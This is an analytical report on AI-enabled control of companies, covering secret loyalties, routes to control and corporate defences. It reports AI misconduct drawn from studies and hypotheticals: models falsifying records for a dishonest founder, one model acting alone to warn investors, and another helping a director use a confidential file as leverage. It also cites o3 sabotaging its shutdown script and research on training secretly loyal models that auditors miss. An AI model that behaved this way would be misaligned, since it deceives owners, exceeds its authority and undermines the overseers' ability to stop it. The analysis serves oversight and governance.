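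The report names three sources of risk. Leaders could get an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It says heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be the most likely to try to gain power this way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next model and start using it to gain power for themselves.

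The same reasoning applies to companies, as the revolts at OpenAI and Market Basket suggest. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive wants to falsify its accounts and needs 50 employees to help. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 will help is about 0.5 per cent. If one AI system with the same chance of refusing does all the work instead, the chance that the plan goes ahead is 90 per cent.

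In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who was closing his company wanted to keep investors from learning about a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records that could have exposed him in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped one director use a confidential personnel file to pressure another before a board vote.

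Differences between models help a dishonest executive, who can choose the supplier and needs only one model that complies. But the same model also behaved differently from run to run. GPT-5.5 refused to help the founder in some runs, and in at least one it contacted the company's lawyer and warned investors against his wishes. An executive who used many copies of a model would therefore risk being exposed by one of them, though the risk would probably be smaller than with 50 employees.

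Developers don't want their models to report people for suspected fraud. OpenAI's models are supposed to refuse illegal requests but not act as enforcers of the law, and Anthropic's Claude is supposed to object or decline rather than take drastic action alone. These rules make sense because a model could be wrong about the fraud and do serious harm, but they remove a check that companies have now. An executive who asks an employee to falsify records has to worry that the employee will tell others. If the executive instead asks a model that only refuses, they can try another model.

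An executive who seized control of the pump maker would still face shareholders, courts and the police, whereas someone who seized a country might control all of them. The executive would also need to keep control of the AI workforce, because a board that held the passwords could dismiss the executive and have the same agents working for a successor that day.

### Loyalty that nobody disclosed

A board's passwords are less useful if the system secretly serves someone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model. If the pump maker's chief executive wrote a bias into the planning system's instructions, the directors could find it by reading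 them, but nothing in the pump maker's records would reveal a bias trained into the model itself.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a warning by Davidson and his co-authors that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. At an AI developer, a loyalty planted in one model might pass to its successors. Someone who planted a loyalty in the AI systems used by a company such as a pump maker would probably have little interest in that company. They might gain more from making AI systems at thousands of companies slightly favour certain suppliers, and such a preference could easily look like an ordinary business judgement.

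*AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who examine only a model's answers can miss them. It also describes a widely used model that looked up a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is at least a visible bias towards one person, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted it. No company is known to have lost control through a secretly loyal model.

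*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* discusses the objection that secret loyalties are not a new problem, since AI researchers have worried about hidden goals for at least a decade. One plausible difference is that a person plants a secret loyalty, and can choose when it takes effect and help to conceal it. But that person's involvement also makes detection easier in some ways, because they have to change the training data or the model, may need accomplices, and have to benefit eventually.

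Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do. Banerjee classifies secret loyalties partly by the range of conditions in which they appear. A loyalty that affects every purchasing decision gives auditors many chances to notice it. One that appears only in a rare situation is harder to find but also less useful to whoever planted it, though a single situation might be enough if it were a vote on who should run the company.

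The person behind a takeover might also not control it. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant joked that an AI's training must have worked well if it took over a country on someone's orders and then handed the country to them. The point was that someone attempting a coup with AI has to trust it with enormous power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A chief executive who replaced every employee with AI agents, for example, would have no employees left to ask whether the agents were telling the truth.

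### Which routes need a misaligned system

None of the five routes to control of a company requires an AI system with aims of its own. An ambitious person could use any of them with a system that follows instructions, and some could shift control away from the owners even if nobody wanted that.

| Route | How a person could use it with an obedient system | Whether it could happen with nobody seeking control | What a system with its own aims would need |
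|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder votes | Buy shares, or influence the systems that advise funds | Partly, since a shared error could decide a contest, but someone still has to stand for election | A person or company to hold the shares |
| Special share classes and contracts | Negotiate a veto, or steer a founder | No, since someone has to ask for the rights | A founder or board that follows its advice |
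| The board | Influence nominations and what directors read | Yes, if directors gradually stop questioning the system | Directors who don't check its work |
| A legal form that lets software run a company | Set up a company and write its instructions | Yes, if the program outlasts the people who set it up | A person to register the company |
| Operational dependence | Threaten to withdraw the system | Yes, through ordinary cost-cutting | Continued access to computers and accounts |

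The evidence is strongest for the dangers that don't involve a misaligned system. Allen Wu and Ami Berg didn't need AI to hold on to, or try to take, companies that weren't theirs, and several current models would help a dishonest founder. At the vending machine, Claudius gave Mihir the top job without anyone having to plan a takeover. The evidence that models act against the people they work for comes almost entirely from simulations designed to provoke that behavior.

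Misalignment still matters because it affects how easily a company can recover. If cost-cutting has left the pump maker dependent on an honest system, the directors can ask that system to help train new planners. A system that aims to keep its position might instead discourage the plan or give the new planners bad information. The risk is greatest for AI developers because, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, agents with aims of their own could pass them on to the models they help build.

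A misaligned system would also need people to sign contracts, hold shares and pay for its computers. An executive who wanted control and believed the system was loyal would do most of these things for it, so the system wouldn't have to persuade people to hand over the company.

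## Which defences would work against each route

Companies have defended themselves against unwelcome bidders, overbearing chief executives and greedy suppliers for decades. Sceptics expect these defences to work against an AI system or its operator too, while people who predict a loss of control expect AI to get around them. Whether they work depends largely on the route, because most of them respond to a visible event, such as a large purchase of shares. An AI system that advises directors or voting shareholders may never cause such an event.

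### Keeping out a bidder

A poison pill is the strongest defence against someone who buys votes. The board can adopt one in a day without asking shareholders. If anyone's stake reaches a set size, usually between 10 and 20 per cent, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares cheaply.

Suppose the pump maker's pill has a 15 per cent trigger and an operator buys 15 million of the 100 million shares. The other shareholders can then buy one new share at half price for each share they own. If they all do, they buy 85 million new shares, which raises the total to 185 million and cuts the operator's stake from 15 per cent to 8.1 per cent. The company was worth $5 billion at $50 a share, and the others have paid in another $2.125 billion, so each share is now worth about $38.50. The value of the operator's stake has fallen from $750 million to about $578 million, and the other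 shareholders have gained the difference.

Few investors have triggered a poison pill on purpose. The software company Trilogy did so in 2008 at a small company called Selectica, whose pill had a trigger of just under 5 per cent, and Trilogy's stake fell from 6.7 to 3.3 per cent. Most bidders negotiate instead. After Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022, the company adopted a pill that made him deal with the board, and ten days later it agreed to sell to him.

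A bidder can also try to elect new directors who will cancel the pill. A staggered board slows this by putting only some of the seats up for election each year. If the pump maker elected three of its nine directors a year, a bidder would have to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), by Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian, studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and found that a staggered board that a bidder couldn't easily get around raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. No bidder defeated such a board by winning two elections.

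The delay that a staggered board causes is well established, but researchers disagree about its effect on shareholders' wealth. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe found in 2017 that companies became more valuable after adopting one, especially if they invested heavily in research. In 2018, Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant effect on average. Large investors mostly dislike staggered boards, and only about one in ten S&P 500 companies still has one.

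Neither defence works against an operator that influences votes without owning shares. Poison pills are triggered by share ownership, and they usually exempt proxies that shareholders give in an ordinary public campaign. A board could try to write a pill that treats funds as one holder if they vote alike on the advice of the same AI system, but a judge would probably see it as much like the one that the Delaware courts struck down in 2021 at the pipeline company Williams. That pill had a 5 per cent trigger and a clause so broad that it could catch investors who merely acted in parallel.

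### Votes that nobody bought

Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed American company's voting shares must disclose the holding. An investor who wants influence over the company has five business days to file, and must state who they are, where the money came from and what they plan to do. Until 2024 the deadline was ten calendar days.

At the pump maker, an operator would cross the disclosure threshold after spending about $250 million, and could keep buying until it filed. In 2013, Bebchuk and three co-authors examined such purchases by activist hedge funds and found that the median fund held 6.3 per cent when it disclosed. Most funds therefore stopped well below the level that triggers a typical poison pill. The rule also depends on investors obeying it. The SEC sued Musk in January 2025, alleging that he disclosed his Twitter stake 11 days late and saved at least $150 million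 by buying from shareholders who didn't know about it.

Disclosure gives the board time to adopt a pill, so the two defences are much stronger together. But it doesn't reveal who shapes the automated bloc's votes. American funds report how they voted once a year, after the meetings are over, and no rule requires them to name the model that advised them. Requiring this would cost little and would let other shareholders see when one system had shaped 15 million votes.

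Passing votes through to the fund's investors would shrink the bloc. If investors with a quarter of its shares voted for themselves, the pump maker's challenger would need 31 per cent of the remaining votes if the bloc supported it, up from 25.5, and 53.2 per cent if the bloc opposed it, down from 57.4. Whoever wrote the fund's policy would have about a third less influence, but still a lot.

A quarter is optimistic for ordinary savers, most of whom ignore the offer. *Voting Choice* (Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko, 2023) presents a model in which investors may keep too many votes for themselves, leaving the better-informed fund manager with less reason to study the questions. Savers who did take up their votes might also ask a chatbot how to use them. If most of them asked the same one, their votes would replace a bloc that a fund manager could be questioned about with one that nobody had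 assembled.

### Special votes with an end date

A time limit on dual-class shares turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period, often seven years. A founder with 9.1 per cent of the pump maker's equity would then go from a majority of the votes to 9.1 per cent of them. Anyone steering the founder, including an AI system or its operator, would also lose most of their influence over the votes.

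A time limit on special voting shares has to be in the charter from the start, since a founder with a majority can block it later. Evidence on company value supports a limit, because the early advantage of dual-class companies fades within six to nine years. But share prices don't measure whether a founder was protecting something other than profit, which is the main objection to time limits at AI developers. If special votes at Anthropic ended after seven years, the founders would lose their majority and the trust would lose its right to elect directors. A buyer could then control the company that trains Claude by acquiring enough Class A shares, so the limit would close the route through special share classes but open the one through shareholder votes.

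In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon criticised fixed dates chosen at listing as arbitrary and preferred limits tied to events such as the founder's departure. The founders' share at Anthropic already has such a limit, since it lapses if too few founders remain. An event-based limit suits a mission better, but it doesn't protect against a founder who stays for thirty years and takes all their advice from one AI system. Bebchuk and Kastiel's version, in which the other shareholders can vote to extend the special rights, deals with that problem if those shareholders judge for themselves.

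Time limits on shares don't affect vetoes granted by contract. Contracts under section 122(18) can't contradict the company's charter, so a company worried about these vetoes could amend its charter to make them expire after, say, three years or require shareholders' approval. This would weaken the company's bargaining position, since an investor will pay less for a veto that expires. There is no evidence yet on how well such clauses work.

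### A board that can check what it hears

Directors are harder to capture if they have information that management didn't prepare. Audit committees of listed American companies can already hire their own advisers at the company's expense. Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code also lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose related to the job. A director at the pump maker could therefore ask for the planning system's logs as well as the ninety-page paper it produced.

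The best evidence for this defence is indirect. Duchin and his colleagues found that outside directors help when information is easy to obtain and hurt when it is hard to obtain, but they compared companies and didn't test advisers. An independent adviser costs money and may use the same model as management. The defence also needs a director who wants to investigate, so nominations are important.

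Rules on nominations can help get at least one outsider onto the board. Italy, for example, reserves at least one board seat at listed companies for candidates put forward by minority shareholders. Many American companies let investors who have held 3 per cent of the shares for three years place candidates on the company's own ballot, but hardly anyone has used this right. One outsider on a board of nine can't outvote a captured majority, but they can ask where a figure came from and have the answer recorded in the minutes.

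Verified records of who may authorise what defend against false authority. The vending machine agents obeyed minutes of a board meeting that never happened, and Berg produced a consent that gave him all of Tracki's shares. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability is separate from permission. Companies record permissions in a register that someone audits, but Neely argues that most have no such register for AI agents.

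At the pump maker, a register would list the purchasing agent alongside the purchasing manager, with a spending limit, an expiry date and the name of the person who granted the authority. An agent that received a surprising instruction would check the register instead of judging whether a document looked real. Banks would have a copy, so a dismissed executive or a disconnected system couldn't keep signing. In a section 225 case, the register would also give a court better evidence than Berg's memory card. But it only shows that an instruction came from people with the authority to give it, so, like section 225, it does little against a captured board.

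### Whether human approval remains a check

Reserved decisions are those a company doesn't let an AI system make alone. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) recommends thinking of an AI system as a very new and junior colleague, and deciding when it should stop and check with someone and what it should show them.

The pump maker's list might include selling a factory, granting a veto and changing the system's own permissions. It should probably also include dismissing the last people who can do the system's work, which might otherwise pass as ordinary cost-cutting. Spending limits have to apply to totals, or an agent could split a $2 million purchase into forty orders of $50,000.

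A short list of board decisions works better than a long one, because a board that meets for 40 hours a year can spend two hours on each of 20 decisions but only six minutes on each of 400.

Even two hours may achieve little if the system is nearly always right. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. A director who expects to find a bad proposal once a year is also looking for something rare, although reading a board paper is a very different task.

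Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong advice from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists were doing their own job and could see the image themselves, whereas directors often have only the system's account of the facts.

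Better AI systems may make the problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with the better system put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the board gains less from informing itself as the system improves.

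A company can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether its reviewers are paying attention. Suppose that two in every hundred of the planning system's proposals are bad. A board that reads closely and catches one of the two has the same 99 per cent approval rate as a board that reads nothing and rejects one proposal at random. Planting flaws in proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, would let the company tell the two boards apart.

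Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's recommendation also helps. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The techniques reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. At the pump maker, directors would write down what they would do about the factory before reading the system's paper. This takes little time, but the directors would need to know enough about the factory to have an opinion.

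Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that approval weakens as a check when errors become rare, but not that it becomes worthless. The experienced radiologists still got nearly half the cases right when the system was wrong, and a company needs to reject only one proposal to keep its factory.

### Running the company without the system

A second supplier limits what the first can demand. Losing the planning system costs the pump maker $5 million a week, so cutting the time needed to replace it from twelve weeks to two would save $50 million each time. A second contract at $4 million a year would pay for itself if the pump maker lost the system more than once every twelve and a half years.

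Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pressed this argument all year. In June 2026, days after Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he called the ability to switch models a test of a company's control, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. Windows Latest (2026) reported that in August he warned that a business relying on a single model might not "remain a firm". He has an interest in saying so, because Microsoft's Copilot lets customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that switches models inside Copilot still depends on Microsoft.

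A second supplier doesn't help if both systems fail together or if nobody checks that the second one works. In either case, the company needs people who can do the job by hand. In March 2019 a cyberattack locked computers at the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. Some plants kept running manually, with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. The BBC put the cost at £45 million. Norsk Hydro was lucky that it had automated recently enough for those workers to still be available.

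Rehearsals would let staff practise running the factories by hand, so the company would not have to rely on luck. Based on the figure of $5 million a week, running one of the pump maker's three factories by hand for two days would cost at most about $500,000. The rehearsal would have to test judgement as well as routine. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite years of automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing failed instruments. Similarly, the pump maker's planners might remember how to enter an order long after they had forgotten how to tell that a schedule was going wrong.

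Companies should also test whether they can stop the system. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders for 45 minutes. According to the SEC, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the machines where it was working properly. Knight lost more than $460 million and within days had to accept a rescue that gave investors the right to roughly 70 per cent of the company. The existing shareholders lost control because staff failed to stop in time a program that had no aims.

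An AI system might also interfere with its own shutdown. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research told models that a script would shut down their computer while they were working on a series of problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Developers have replaced o3 several times since, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Storing the script where the model could edit it was a design flaw that still matters.

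In an October 2026 essay, Nadella argued that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He wants companies to assume that a model could be compromised, as they do with powerful employees, and to keep the controls on it outside the model. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

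Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, says companies should avoid "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model runs inside opaque software while another opaque model monitors it. No model should verify its own work, and no important outcome should depend on a single model. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter, so that an auditor could reconstruct what happened without asking the model.

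These rules are sensible, and most are older than AI. Nadella traces the one about outside controls to information security in the 1970s. The rules would work well against the purchasing agent that keeps signing orders after its dismissal, and against a planning system that hides a change of plan. They would do much less about advice, because a planning system with no permissions, whose every word is on record, can still persuade nine directors to sell a factory. Stopping a model takes a second, but replacing the work it was doing takes far longer, so a company can only stop a model it relies on if it has also rehearsed working without it.

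### What developers and Congress might add

An ordinary company can't implement some defences itself, because they concern how developers build the models. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, must stay within the bounds that operators set, and must not expand their goals. Any AI system that a model delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Operators can't override the code's red lines. After a six-week consultation, Microsoft plans to revise the code and use it to guide development from 2027.

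Without the rule on delegation, an agent could keep working through its helpers after someone had switched it off. But nobody yet knows how closely a model trained on the code would follow it. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models and doesn't specify who counts as authorised. Allen Wu remained Arm China's registered legal representative for almost two years after his board had dismissed him, so a model that used the register to decide who was authorised would have continued to obey him.

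In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring approval for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In an earlier version from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), its stated purpose was federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI.

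Senator John Kennedy also planned a bill in September to require an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. The White House has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Of these measures, the evaluators and auditors would help the pump maker most, because they could look for secret loyalties at the developer. The liability rule might not help, because a customer may not count as a third party. The bills' main provisions concern dangerous models and would not change the rules on who votes a company's shares or advises its board.

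### When one defence weakens another

A poison pill that blocks a hostile operator also protects a captured board from a bidder who would replace it. Suppose the pump maker's directors have followed a bad planning system for years, and the shares have fallen from $50 to $35. A bidder offers $48 a share, intending to replace the directors and the system, and the board adopts a pill. Under Delaware law, the board must show that it reasonably saw a threat and responded in proportion, and the planning system can write a long, careful justification for the board overnight.

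Courts have given boards wide discretion to use these defences. The industrial gas company Air Products spent a year trying to buy its rival Airgas, which had both a poison pill and a staggered board. Air Products won three board seats, but its nominees then agreed with the other directors that its final offer of $70 a share was too low. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the pill stand. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell to another company for $143 a share, so its directors may well have been right. The case shows that a board with strong takeover defences can refuse an offer that many of its shareholders want to accept.

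Poison pills that expire quickly reduce this problem. ISS has long opposed directors who adopt a pill lasting more than a year without a shareholder vote, which gives boards a reason to let pills expire. If proxy advisers stop publishing standard recommendations, boards will lose some of that pressure. Either way, a captured board with staggered terms has more time to wait out its critics.

Shutdown involves a similar conflict. If one person can stop the planning system at any time, the company can act quickly in an emergency, but that person can also halt production to win an argument with the board. Requiring two people makes abuse harder but delay more likely. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so even a short wait for a second person's approval would have been expensive. A reasonable compromise is to let one person pause the system but require two to restart it or change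 its instructions, though this doesn't protect against a chief executive who would gain from a standstill.

A model that accepts correction from authorised people will also accept it from an executive who has taken over the board's passwords. Using more suppliers makes a company less dependent on each one, but it also gives more outsiders access to the company's plans and accounts. All three bills would give the government the power to block a dangerous model, but a customer using that model could then lose its system overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

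The legal form that lets software run a company is the only route whose defences nobody can yet judge. These are mainly proposed rules, such as the capital requirements in Delaware's draft and the duty it would impose to be able to terminate the agent.

| Route | Defence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder votes | Poison pill | Strong against a buyer of shares; it doesn't reach someone who only influences votes |
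| | Staggered board | Strong that it delays a takeover; disputed on whether shareholders gain |
| | Disclosure at 5 per cent | Moderate; it warns boards about purchases, but not about shared voting models |
| | Votes passed through to fund investors | Weak, since few savers use them |
| Special share classes and contracts | Time limits on special votes | Moderate on company value; none on protecting a mission |
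| | Expiry dates or shareholder votes for contractual vetoes | None yet |
| The board | Independent information | Moderate but indirect |
| | Nomination rules | Weak |
| | Verified records of authority | Moderate against forgery, from individual cases; no help against directors who validly approve everything |
| A legal form that lets software run a company | Required capital and power to terminate the agent | None yet |
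| Operational dependence | Decisions reserved to humans | Strong evidence that approval weakens when errors are rare |
| | Second supplier | Weak; the Fable 5 suspension was short and mild |
| | Rehearsed operation without the system | Moderate, from cyberattacks and aviation |
| | Tested shutdown | Moderate, from failures such as Knight Capital's |
| | Developers' codes and the bills in Congress | None yet |
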